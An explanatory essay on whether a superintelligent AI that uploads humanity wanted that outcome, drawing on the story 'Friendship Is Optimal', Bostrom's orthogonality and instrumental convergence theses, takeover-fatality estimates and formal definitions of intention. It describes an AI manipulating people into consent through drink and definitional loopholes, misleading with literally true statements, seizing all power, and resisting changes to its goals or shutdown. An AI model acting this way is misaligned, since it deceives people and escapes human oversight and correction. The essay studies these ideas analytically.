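# Would a Superintelligent AI Want the World It Makes? Inferring an AI's Preferences from What It Does

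## The uploading scenario and the terms it needs

The uploading scenario is a thought experiment in which a superintelligence becomes too powerful for any person, government or rival machine to oppose. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning. In the scenario, it takes the Earth apart and builds computers out of the material. Along the way it uploads every human, which means it copies each person's mind into a computer that then runs the copy. Philosophers disagree about whether the person survives this or only leaves behind a successor with the same memories. At the end, the planet and all human bodies are gone, and several billion minds are running on a very large machine.

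Suppose an observer, either outside this machine or one of the minds inside it, asks whether the AI wanted this outcome. An AI could produce the same outcome for very different reasons, some of which involve no interest in uploaded humans at all. So the fact that nobody could have stopped the AI from doing something else doesn't show that it wanted this outcome.

### A case from fiction

The pseudonymous writer Iceman worked out the scenario in detail in "Friendship Is Optimal", a story published online in 2012. Iceman announced it on the web forum LessWrong as a story about an optimizer, a system that searches for the actions that best serve a fixed goal. The following account of the plot comes from the TV Tropes guide to the story, which its readers compiled.

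The toy company Hasbro commissions an online game set in the world of its cartoon *My Little Pony*. Hanna, who heads the studio and is a leading AI researcher, builds an AI to run the game in the character of the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia. Readers usually call it CelestAI. Hanna gives it a single drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI can do this more completely for people who live inside the game than for people who play it, so it invents uploading, which destroys a person's body and moves the person into the game as a pony.

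CelestAI may not upload anyone, or alter anyone's mind, without that person's spoken or written consent. But the person need not be informed or sober. CelestAI plies Lars, who is making money from the game, with drink to make him easier to persuade. According to TV Tropes, a yes blurted out in anger also counts. CelestAI may not coerce anyone either, but its programming defines coercion in a way that lets it arrange events until a reluctant person gives in.

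Nearly everyone agrees to upload. Society decays as people leave their jobs for the game, which gives those who remain another reason to go. The last man on Earth never agrees and dies in his own body. Shortly afterwards, CelestAI begins to turn the planet into computers, then the rest of the Milky Way, then other galaxies. Its test for being human seems to depend on brain structure. One alien species with six limbs passes and is offered uploading, but CelestAI breaks up the other alien species for raw material.

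Some readers took this for a happy ending, and TV Tropes notes that others had to explain to them that the story was meant as cosmic horror. Iceman has since come to doubt the premise, writing in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) that no existing AI looks like CelestAI. The story is still a convenient example because the reader knows CelestAI's motive, which Hanna wrote down. A character in the story would have to infer that motive using only what CelestAI does and says.

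### Ends, means and limits

Working backwards requires a few distinctions, most of them familiar from ordinary life.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps to achieve something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) points out that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to fill in tax returns, but people file them to avoid trouble that would get in the way of what they do care about. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Many people value their own survival for itself. An AI might not, and still protect itself with great energy because it cannot finish its work if someone switches it off. Effort and persistence are therefore poor evidence of whether a goal is final or instrumental.

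A side effect is a foreseen result that is neither the agent's end nor its means. A woman who drives to work knows that she is wearing down her tyres, but the wear is not her reason for driving and doesn't help her get there. When CelestAI converts the Earth, all the animals die. Their deaths look like a side effect, because its goal doesn't involve animals and it needs the matter, not the deaths. The distinction is less clear than with the tyres, because taking an animal's matter is almost the same act as killing it.

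A constraint removes options from an agent, whatever the agent would prefer among them. A lorry with a speed limiter set to 90 kilometres an hour may travel at exactly 90 on an empty motorway, but we can't tell from its speed whether the driver would like to do 95 or 130. CelestAI's consent rule is also a constraint. It kept the last man out of the game for as long as he lived, and an onlooker who did not know about the rule might have thought CelestAI respected his wishes.

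Finally, a delegated goal is one that an agent pursues because someone else set it or holds it. A travel agent who hates the sea will still do a good job of booking a client's cruise, and will cancel it if the client changes their mind. The goal is delegated only while the agent still pursues it for that reason. A woman whose parents gave her a love of music isn't carrying out their wishes when she plays the cello as an adult, and she wouldn't stop if they changed their minds. By this test, CelestAI's goal came from Hanna but is not delegated. CelestAI expands across the galaxies, well past anything Hanna had provided for, and her intentions no longer constrain it.

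### Six explanations of one world

We can use these terms to set out six explanations for the same outcome, in which the planet has been turned into computers and every human has been uploaded.

1. The AI values uploads for their own sake. Human minds running on computers are its final goal, as a full album is for a stamp collector.
2. The AI values satisfied human preferences, and uploading is the cheapest way to satisfy them. A mind in a computer needs no food or land, and a change to its surroundings costs next to nothing. Had it been cheaper to please people in their bodies, they would still have bodies.
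3. The AI is carrying out an instruction. Somebody told it to upload everyone, or told it something vaguer that it interpreted in this way. The goal is delegated.
4. The AI wants matter and energy for some purpose unconnected with humans, and a constraint bars it from ending any mind. Eight billion people are living on top of the material. Uploading them clears the site without a death, at any rate by the AI's definition of death.
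5. The AI keeps humans for trade or as insurance. It may expect to meet some other power that cares what became of them, or suspect that somebody is watching and will one day call it to account. The uploads are goods in storage.
6. The AI has no wants. The outcome comes out of a search, in which a program tries many plans and puts the top-scoring one into effect, or out of a habit that the system learned in training and goes on repeating on a vastly larger scale.

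We can't rule out any of these motives just because they seem too odd for such a clever machine. Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill can serve silly ends as well as wise ones. Bostrom doesn't need to deny that a fully rational being would reject silly ends. That claim relies on a richer notion of reason, and his thesis requires only that a machine could plan superbly without being fully rational in that sense.

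Where wanting begins is partly a matter of definition, so two observers might agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about whether the sixth explanation is true of it. People say that a car "didn't want to start", and Bostrom warns against taking such talk seriously, whether about cars or computers. But he also allows that a highly intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and he is prepared to call such a system motivated if someone could build it to pursue a given final goal. On that usage, a search that reliably steers the world towards uploads has uploads as its goal, and the first explanation covers it. The learned habit is a better candidate for an AI without wants. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom suggests that an agent may only "have" a set of motivations if they are functionally integrated with its decision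 processes, and a habit that continues regardless of its results would seem to fail that condition.

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. CelestAI comes closest to the second, but Hanna's wording prescribes the means as well as the end. If someone wants above all to stay human-shaped, CelestAI won't allow it, however easily it could. It offers instead to alter their mind so that they enjoy being a pony, an offer Lars accepts after a miserable first month. So part of what CelestAI pursues is unrelated to what people would choose, and its conduct also shows signs of a constraint.

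### What depends on the answer

Which of these explanations is correct matters in practice to the uploaded people. All six fit the AI's behavior up to the day it completes the last upload, but they imply different futures after that.

| Explanation | What the AI does after the last upload | What would change its course |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads for their own sake | Builds more computers and runs more minds, or more copies, contented or not | A more efficient way to make uploads |
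| Satisfied preferences | Keeps adjusting each person's life to what that person prefers | A cheaper or fuller way to satisfy people, bodies included |
| An instruction | Stops, or waits for further orders | A new order from whoever it obeys |
| Matter and energy, with a ban on ending minds | Runs the minds on as little hardware as the ban permits | A loophole in the ban, or its removal |
| Trade or insurance | Keeps the minds in a condition that a buyer or a judge would accept | Proof that nobody will ever ask after them |
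| No wants | Continues whatever the search or habit produces | Circumstances unlike those that shaped it |

Later in the story, CelestAI has so much hardware that it runs its worlds many times faster than real time. It also lets some uploaded people die if they ask to and it is convinced that dying would satisfy their values. An AI that wanted matter and energy, and tolerated humans only because of a ban, would have no reason to spend hardware on speeding up their lives, and it could not let them die without breaking the ban. An AI that collected uploads would presumably also refuse to let them die. We would expect both behaviors from an AI that values satisfied preferences, but they do not prove that CelestAI is one, since an AI that kept humans for trade might also treat them well to please a customer.

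The explanations also differ in how far people could still change the AI's course. Bostrom observes that an agent with a final goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, because a future version of itself with other goals would no longer pursue the present one. An AI that values uploads for their own sake should therefore resist any attempt to persuade or reprogram it to value something else. An AI that is carrying out an instruction might abandon the project if the right person told it to. But if its goal is to fulfill the original order to the letter, a revised order threatens that goal too, and the AI might not stop.

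An AI's motives may also change over time. Bostrom lists circumstances in which an agent would deliberately change its own final goals, including when it needs others to trust it. If others can inspect its goals, the agent can make a promise credible by making it a final goal to keep that promise. An AI that stored humans purely for trade could find that its trading partners insist on a sincere custodian, and could modify itself to become one. The fifth explanation would then have been true at the time of the uploading but no longer true a thousand years later.

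### What an observer could go on

The most obvious evidence is the finished world. To infer anything from it, an observer has to know the feasible set, which is all the outcomes the agent could have brought about. A traveller eating a cheese sandwich may love cheese, or the kiosk may have had nothing else left. Even an AI that no one can oppose has a limited feasible set. CelestAI's probes need a very long time to reach other stars, and the consent rule prevented it from uploading the last man while he refused.

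An observer might have a record of the AI's choices along the way as well as the end state. Such a record is evidence about the AI's revealed preferences, which are what an agent's choices show it ranks higher among the options it had. Its stated preferences are what it says it prefers. If a man tells his friends he would rather be at the gym but spends every free evening on the sofa while the gym across the road is open, he has a stated preference for the gym and a revealed preference for the sofa.

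Even a complete record covers only part of the agent's policy, the rule that gives its action in every situation, including those that never come up. A babysitter may plan to read to the child if he wakes and to phone the parents if he has a fever. On a quiet night she does neither, so someone watching her through the window does not learn what she would do about a fever. The six explanations differ mainly in the parts of the policy that cover situations that did not arise during the uploading of humanity.

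Researchers who infer motives from conduct commonly represent a motive as a reward function, which gives each state or action a number. A woman looking for a flat might give 3 points for a balcony and subtract 1 point for every ten minutes of travel to work. A flat with no balcony, ten minutes away, then scores −1, and a flat with a balcony, half an hour away, scores 0. If she works this out properly, she takes the second. If she is tired and signs for the first flat she sees, the one without a balcony, her reward function is the same but her planner has changed. A planner is the procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. An onlooker who assumed she had chosen carefully would wrongly conclude that she cares little about balconies.

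The AI's own statements are another kind of evidence, but CelestAI shows how they can mislead. It rarely lies outright, because people who caught it lying would stop trusting it. Instead, it gets its way through omissions and exact wording. When Lars objects that arranging events until people give in amounts to coercion, it answers that this isn't coercion under the definition it was given. The answer is true, but it would mislead anyone who didn't know the definition.

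An observer could learn more about an AI's preferences by changing its situation and watching how its behaviour changed than by only listening to it. Nobody can impose such a test on a machine that no one can oppose, but its situation sometimes changes anyway, as CelestAI's did when it met the aliens with six limbs. Until then, its conduct was equally consistent with caring about the human species and with caring about whatever satisfies a certain written definition. Its offer to the aliens was evidence that it cared about the definition.

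The last kind of evidence is the AI's origin, along with anything an inspection of its internal workings might reveal. Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will pursue, and two of them rest on origins. If competent designers gave it a goal, it will probably pursue that goal. If it was made by copying a human mind, it may have inherited that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could have corrupted them. The third is to identify intermediate aims that would serve almost any final goal, which helps less here because it predicts the same behaviour from AIs that want different things. Origins are limited as evidence too. Anyone who read Hanna's notes on the first day would have learned CelestAI's goal and the consent rule, but might still not have foreseen what would happen to the galaxies, which Hanna forgot to consider when she wrote the limits.

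## Whether producing an outcome shows that it was wanted

The simplest case for saying that the AI wanted its world starts from its power. If a cook's soufflé collapses, nobody concludes that he wanted a flat soufflé, because he was trying for something better and fell short. A superintelligence that nobody can oppose will seldom fall short, so it seems fair to assume that it got what it was after. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

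1. The AI could have produced many other worlds, including worlds without a single upload.
2. It foresaw that its plan would lead to this one.
3. It chose that plan over the others.
4. An agent that knowingly chooses one outcome when it could have had another prefers the one it chose.
5. So the AI preferred this world, and since this world is full of uploaded humans, the AI wanted uploaded humans.

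The AI surely could have produced other worlds, but the argument depends on which ones. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) count an action as intended only if the agent had at least one alternative, so they would not say that a person with epilepsy intends to have a seizure. If someone acts with a gun to his head, their verdict depends on whether we count refusing and being killed as one of his options. An AI with a built-in ban on killing raises the same difficulty, because we could say either that it had the option of killing everyone and declined, or that it never had the option.

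An agent can also fail to foresee what it will cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which a man, Louis, is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend to run him over. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes of that kind, but it would still have to take risks. A family that insures its house for thirty years and never has a fire has paid a lot of money and got nothing back. They bought the insurance because they preferred the gamble as a whole, even though this was not the outcome they liked best.

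The word "chose" assumes that the AI compared its plan with others. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who realises he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. He produces the outcome he had in mind, but he never decided to. An AI that runs on a learned habit might also fill a planet with uploads without comparing that plan with any other.

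Even a deliberate choice doesn't prove a strict preference. A shopper choosing between two identical tins has to take one, even if she prefers neither. So if the AI foresaw the results correctly and planned without mistakes, we can conclude only that it ranked no world it could have made higher than this one. In symbols, if u is its reward function and w* is the world it made, then u(w*) ≥ u(w) for every world w it could have made.

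This is a statement about whole worlds, but the last step of the argument turns it into a statement about one feature. The finished world has countless other features, including a lack of trees and a great deal of waste heat. If the reasoning showed that the AI wanted the uploads, it would equally show that the AI wanted the heat. People buy houses with damp cellars because they like the garden or can afford the price, so the purchase doesn't show that they like damp.

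### An AI that values only computing capacity

A numerical example shows how little the choice reveals. Suppose an AI values only computing capacity, and a constraint prevents it from ending any mind. It has three conceivable plans for the Earth.

| Plan | Computing capacity gained | Does the constraint allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the Earth alone | 0 | Yes |
| Upload everyone and convert the planet | 100 | Yes |
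| Kill everyone and convert the planet | 101 | No |

The AI uploads everyone, even though it places no value on uploads and they take up the one unit of hardware that it would have gained by killing everyone.

Now suppose an observer knows these capacities and the constraint, but not what value the AI places on having uploads in the world. Call that value v, measured in the same units. Uploading everyone then scores 100 + v and leaving the Earth alone scores 0. The AI will upload everyone as long as 100 + v is at least 0, so the observer can conclude only that v is at least −100. The AI would do the same whether it adored uploads, was indifferent to them, or found them so repugnant that it would give up 90 units to be rid of them, since even then uploading would score 10 and leaving the Earth alone would score 0.

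An observer who doesn't know about the constraint will make a larger mistake. She thinks the AI could have killed everyone for a score of 101, so she infers that 100 + v is at least 101, and therefore that the AI values uploads by at least one unit. Her arithmetic is correct, but she treats killing everyone as an available option when the constraint forbids it, so she mistakes the effect of the ban for affection.

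We can learn more by asking whether the AI would still upload everyone if it could get 100 units elsewhere, say from an empty planet. Suppose its machinery can convert only one planet, since otherwise it would take both and we would learn nothing. If each planet yields 100 units, an AI that values only capacity has no reason to favour either. If the empty planet yields 101, it leaves the Earth alone. An AI that also values uploads at 30 units chooses the Earth until the empty planet yields more than 130. In general, an AI that values uploads at v units switches once the empty planet yields more than 100 + v, so we can infer v from the point at which it switches. Researchers can run such tests on present-day systems.

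### Intended and merely foreseen results

The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed tests for separating what an agent intends from what it merely foresees. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he compares two bomber pilots who expect to cause the same deaths. Terror Bomber plans to frighten the enemy into surrender by killing children. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory and knows the explosion will kill the children in the school next door.

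Bratman's tests concern the role of the deaths in each man's planning. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, while Strategic Bomber only has to work out how to hit the factory. If a proposed troop movement would cause the enemy to evacuate the school, Terror Bomber has to reject it, but Strategic Bomber can go ahead with it. If the children do leave, Terror Bomber will look for another way to reach them, while Strategic Bomber will bomb the factory as planned and may be relieved that they are gone.

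By these tests, our AI does not intend the deaths of the Earth's animals. It makes no plans to bring them about, and it wouldn't chase an animal that escaped into space. But it does intend to upload the humans. It has to work out how to scan eight billion brains, reject any construction schedule that leaves anyone unscanned, and try again if a scan fails. So an agent can intend something it doesn't value, just as a dental patient intends to have a tooth drilled. A stronger sign of interest in the uploads would be effort that neither the capacity nor the constraint requires, such as work to make the uploads' lives pleasant.

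### Formal definitions of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the distinction mathematically. In its basic definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he would not have lit the fire if he were going to get it anyway, but he did not intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

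We can do the same with the AI. We could guarantee it 100 units of capacity if it leaves the Earth alone. Leaving the Earth alone would then score 100, as much as converting it, so the AI intended to gain the capacity. We could instead guarantee that someone else, perhaps a charity with computers on the Moon, will upload everyone if the AI leaves the Earth alone. Leaving the Earth alone would still score 0, so the AI did not intend the uploads.

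That seems to contradict Bratman's tests, but the answer changes if we describe the situation differently. Suppose that once the charity has uploaded everyone, the ground is free for building. The AI could then skip the uploading and go straight to construction, for the same 100 units. Ward and colleagues count a step as intended if the agent would skip it on learning that it was going to happen anyway, so on this description the AI intended the uploads as a means. By the same test, a robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished.

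Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same ambiguity in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone can pull a lever to send it round a loop of track where a man is standing, and hitting him will stop it. If we model the collision and the man's death as separate events, the person who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death, since the collision would stop the trolley even if the man survived. If our model includes only the death, the same person intends the death. In the uploading scenario, we might separate "the humans are off the site" from "the humans are running on computers". In that model, the AI intended to clear the site but did not intend the life that people lead afterwards.

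The definitions use diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. The diagram must match the agent's own beliefs, which an observer can't learn just by looking at the world the agent has made.

An agent may also act for several reasons at once. Suppose the AI values the capacity at 100 units and the uploads at 50, so converting the Earth scores 150. Leaving the Earth alone would score 100 if only the capacity were guaranteed and 50 if only the uploads were, so the AI would still convert it. If both were guaranteed, leaving the Earth alone would also score 150, and the AI would have no reason to convert it. Both definitions classify as intended the smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would remove the agent's reason to act. That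 set contains the capacity and the uploads but not the waste heat, because guaranteeing the heat would make no difference.

In these calculations, the constraint must remove killing everyone from the AI's options. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition then implies that the AI intended to gain capacity, as before. If we leave killing everyone among the options, with its score of 101, then uploading everyone, at 100, was not the AI's best option to begin with, and the definition gives the odd result that the AI intended nothing by uploading everyone.

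Their definition leaves the choice of alternatives to whoever builds the model, and they use an example to show why that choice matters. An agent can save Tom and Jim, which would ruin his new shoes, save George and keep his shoes clean, or do nothing. He saves George. Comparing this with doing nothing shows only that he intended to save George. We have to compare it with saving Tom and Jim to see that he also intended to keep his shoes clean. Similarly, we could detect a wish to keep humans alive only by comparing what the AI does with an option in which they die, and the constraint has removed that option.

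Ward and colleagues also revise the earlier work, which they fault for allowing an agent to intend an outcome that it could not influence. They imagine an algorithm that picks videos to maximise viewing time, and a viewer who sometimes falls asleep with the app running. This adds to the viewing time, but nothing the algorithm does sends the viewer to sleep, so by their definition it doesn't intend the extra hours. Similarly, if humanity had been about to upload itself whatever the AI did, the AI would not have intended the upload.

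These calculations work out what an agent intended from its values and beliefs, but our observer has to start from its behaviour. Ward and colleagues offer a second version of their definition for that purpose, which relies only on how a system's behaviour changes when someone fixes an outcome in advance.

### Goals that almost any AI would share

The capacity in the example might be only a means to something else. In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that gaining resources would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, as would surviving, protecting its existing goals, improving its own reasoning and developing better technology.

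He argues that an AI could want unlimited resources even if its final goal is modest. An AI that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to build defences around the planet and computers to work out how best to run it. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck that there were 32. Each check would add less than the one before, but the AI would carry on if it had nothing better to do.

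When an AI turns a planet into computers, we learn little about its final goal, because an AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi would do this and so would one that values uploaded minds. Even cooperation with people can be instrumental. Bostrom describes a pi-calculating AI that treats humans well as long as this produces more digits, and destroys them as soon as it expects that to produce more.

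Keeping the humans is harder to explain this way. Bostrom points out that humans are made of usable matter and could be a threat. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, and that taking them apart is probably easier than protecting everything against whatever they build next. This is a good reason not to leave people undisturbed on Earth, but a weaker reason not to upload them, since an upload on the AI's own hardware would have trouble building a rival.

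### Why an AI might keep humans anyway

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed that if AIs seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions, about half of the people alive at the time would die. He put the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He called the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative, so the numbers are unreliable as forecasts. His reasons are more useful, because they show how many different motives could lead an AI to spare humans.

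An AI that expands into space at full speed would kill everyone as a by-product, by boiling the oceans or dismantling the planet. According to Greenblatt, keeping people physically alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, which would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually control. Keeping them only as uploads might use closer to a trillionth. A reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a similar range for what an AI would gain by killing people. Even a very weak motive might therefore be enough for an AI to keep people alive.

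One possible motive is that the AI cares a little about humans for their own sake, perhaps because of its training. Another is trade with beings who might exist and would offer the AI something to keep humans alive, such as aliens it might meet later. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want, because each predicts that the other will do the same. And an AI that suspects it is in a simulation might spare humans in case whoever runs it rewards the AI for doing so.

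A weak motive to rescue people could still fail. An AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed too long. Several AIs might be racing one another, and any that stopped to rescue people would lose ground. Or the AI might never get round to it, as people and organisations often neglect easy things that are very low on their list. Greenblatt estimated a chance of around 70% that a small motive would exist and be sufficient.

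In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on the forum GreaterWrong, one sceptical reader put the chance that the AI would care even slightly about humans, including through trade, at no more than 10–15%. The reader also doubted that a preference about humans would survive in a recognisable form. For example, the AI might fill its computers with crude simulated people who constantly congratulate it. Others questioned whether an AI that cared slightly would give up a fixed share of its resources, when a billionth of them could be a whole galaxy.

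The same discussion produced an argument for uploading. An AI that has just taken over does not yet know who its customers will be. Some might want humans with a star system of their own, while others might be curious collectors who would prefer an untouched copy. Uploads suit the widest range of buyers, and the AI could rebuild the bodies and the solar system later. Greenblatt was surprised, because he thought that keeping humans physically alive would take few extra resources and that much of the effort to do so would come from a wish to respect their preferences.

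Of all these motives, only caring about humans for their own sake resembles what the argument from power set out to prove. In later estimates from that discussion, Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive for no outside reward. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. The two figures rest on different conditions, so we can't compare them directly. But if he is even roughly right, someone who wakes up as an upload should take seriously the possibility that the AI is keeping them for trade.

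### What counts as wanting

So far we have assumed that the AI wants something, and asked only what. Under the sixth explanation it wants nothing, because a search or a learned habit produces the uploads. Whether this could be true of such a capable machine depends on what wanting is.

David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if she also wants something, such as to stay dry. Many later philosophers define desire by its role in action. Robert Stalnaker, in *Inquiry* (1984), describes a desire for something as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By this standard, as in Bostrom's usage, a search that reliably steers the world towards uploads wants them, so the sixth explanation is false of it.

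A habit is harder to classify. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees that isn't already on. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he isn't trying to avoid silence. He has a disposition to act, but Quinn found it hard to see how it gave him any reason to turn on radios. If an AI converted planet after planet from a similar disposition, a defender of Stalnaker's view might call that a strange desire. Someone persuaded by Quinn's example would say the disposition lacks whatever makes desires intelligible.

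In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett describes predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and assuming it will act accordingly. We expect a chess computer to save its queen, for example, even though we can't trace what its circuits are doing. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover. On this view, the search that produces uploads again has wants. The habit has them only to the extent that we can keep predicting it this way, and those predictions may fail when circumstances change. If the AI carried on uploading shop dummies after it ran out of people, we would predict its behaviour better from how it was built than from what it supposedly wants.

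On other theories, wanting depends on something inside the agent. Timothy Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), drew on research into the brain's reward system to argue that wanting something for its own sake is treating it as a reward, which means that representing it as achieved drives a certain kind of learning. A search that scores its plans and executes the best one, but learns nothing from the result, would then want nothing, however well it planned. Rewards in training produce a learned habit, but once the AI stops learning, nothing functions as a reward for it. An AI would be a good candidate for wanting uploads in Schroeder's sense only if it kept learning and each completed upload reinforced whatever had produced it.

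Other philosophers tie desire to feeling. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who can't act but who hope for sun and feel disappointed when it rains. If they have desires, desire cannot just be a disposition to act. And if desire requires feeling, an AI that feels nothing has no wants, whatever it does. The sixth explanation would then be true of every unfeeling AI, including one built from the start to maximise uploads. Bostrom avoids this requirement. He thinks an AI could pursue a goal without the inner tug that people feel and sometimes resist, and he dislikes the term "AI drives" because it suggests such a tug.

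### Steering without desire

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. If its owner sets it for heads and tosses a coin, the coin lands heads, because the device erases any history in which it lands tails. In the story, the owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device can't process English, so he holds up a photograph of her and sets the device to get her far away from the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air.

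Yudkowsky has since added a note saying that the example is not about an AI and that his point concerned the complexity of human values. But the device is also a good test of the argument from power to wanting. The Outcome Pump can reliably bring about extremely unlikely events, but it doesn't foresee anything, compare plans, have beliefs, learn or feel. If it wants anything, it does so only in a very thin sense, perhaps the one that Dennett would allow. So even enormous power over outcomes doesn't require the kind of choice that the argument assumes.

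An obvious reply is that whether the AI wants the outcome makes no difference to the people it affects. Anyone standing near the building needs to know what the pump is set to do, not whether it wants anything. Likewise, the uploaded people want to know whether the AI will keep their computers running, and for that they only need to know what outcomes it acts to bring about.

For prediction, this reply seems right. Whether the AI has real desires might matter to someone asking if thwarting it would wrong it, but the uploads have more urgent concerns. They still need to know what the AI is set to achieve, and they can't infer that from the result alone. A passer-by who saw the explosion might reasonably conclude that somebody had set the pump to blow up buildings. A pump set for "a hundred units of computing capacity and nobody dead" and a pump set for "everybody uploaded" could both leave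 behind a planet-sized computer full of human minds. Their results would differ only if there were an easier way to reach one target that missed the other.

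## What the finished world shows about its maker

An observer who arrives after the last upload can count the minds on the planet-sized computer and see what has become of the Moon, but she has no record of the AI's earlier choices. AI researchers have worked on a smaller version of this problem, in which a robot enters a house for the first time and tries to infer from the state of the rooms what the residents want.

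*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which a woman called Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase. Vases break easily, so she has probably been careful not to knock it over, and the robot should be careful too. The robot can infer much less from the carpet, which would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it.

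Shah and colleagues built their method to infer what humans want, and they did not extend it to AIs. Our observer would have to do so, and some of the method's assumptions are less likely to hold when the maker of the world is a machine.

### How to infer a reward function from one state

The method describes each state of the room by a short list of features, such as the number of broken vases and whether Alice is standing on a carpet. Alice's reward function gives each feature a weight, and θ is the set of these weights. The robot sees a single state, s₀, and has to infer θ from it.

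It first needs an assumption about how Alice acts. Because people don't always take the best action, Shah and colleagues assume that she is noisily rational. She chooses almost at random between two actions if she can expect nearly the same long-run reward from each, but nearly always takes the better one if the difference is large. The probability that she takes an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is roughly the total reward she can expect after taking it.

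The robot then considers every past that could have led to the room it sees. For any given θ, it works out how probable each of these pasts is and adds the probabilities up:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋ₙ) × ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here p(s₋ₙ) is the probability that Alice started in state s₋ₙ, n steps ago. The term π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) is the probability that someone with her weights would take action aₜ in state sₜ, and P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the probability that this action leads to the next state. The product ∏ multiplies the last two probabilities over the n steps of one past, and the sum Σ runs over all pasts that end in s₀.

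Finally, the robot chooses the θ that makes p(s₀ | θ) as large as possible, meaning the wants that would have made this room most probable. It starts from a guess and improves it in small steps, with more probable pasts counting for more at each step. Shah and colleagues also include a prior, an assumption about which weights are likely, made before the robot has seen anything.

Suppose Alice can cross the room by two equally short routes, one of which goes over the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route half the time, so it survives one crossing with probability 0.5. If she does care, it survives with probability, say, 0.95. After one crossing, an intact vase favours the idea that she cares by less than two to one. The probability that the vase survives ten crossings is about 0.001 if she doesn't care and 0.6 if she does, so an intact vase then favours the idea that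 she cares by about 600 to one.

### What the robot learned about Alice

Shah and colleagues tried this in five small simulated grid worlds. The inferred reward is usually highest in the observed state, so a robot that followed it alone would tend to stand still. They therefore also gave the robot an incomplete goal and had it pursue a weighted sum of the two.

| Scene | What the method inferred | What the robot did |
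|---|---|---|
| A vase in the way | Alice dislikes broken vases | Walked round the vase |
| A toy train on a track | She dislikes broken trains but doesn't care where the train is | Went by the carpet and broke nothing |
| Two apples in a basket that started empty | She wants apples in baskets | Picked more apples, though its given goal was blank |
| One of two batteries gone, train still running | She wants the train to run and doesn't want batteries | Put the last battery in the train |
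| A vase far from Alice's route | Almost nothing about vases | Walked over the vase and broke it |

Simpler methods did worse on most of these tests. One penalised every departure from the observed state, and its robot broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The full method gave the train's position no weight, since no preference Alice might have had would help explain where the train was.

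In the battery scene, Alice used up a battery to keep the train going. The finished room would look nearly the same whether she wanted the train to run or wanted to get rid of batteries, and the method oddly attributed both preferences to her. This did no harm there, because either preference would lead the robot to put the last battery in the train.

The same confusion could do more harm in the uploading scenario. The AI turned rock into computers, so it may have wanted computers or it may have detested rock. Similarly, the number of uploads rose as the number of living bodies fell. An AI that treasured uploads would produce the same world as an AI that found bodies repugnant but could not end a mind. The uploaded people would fare very differently under the two, because the AI that wanted to be rid of bodies would already have what it wanted and would have no further use for the uploads.

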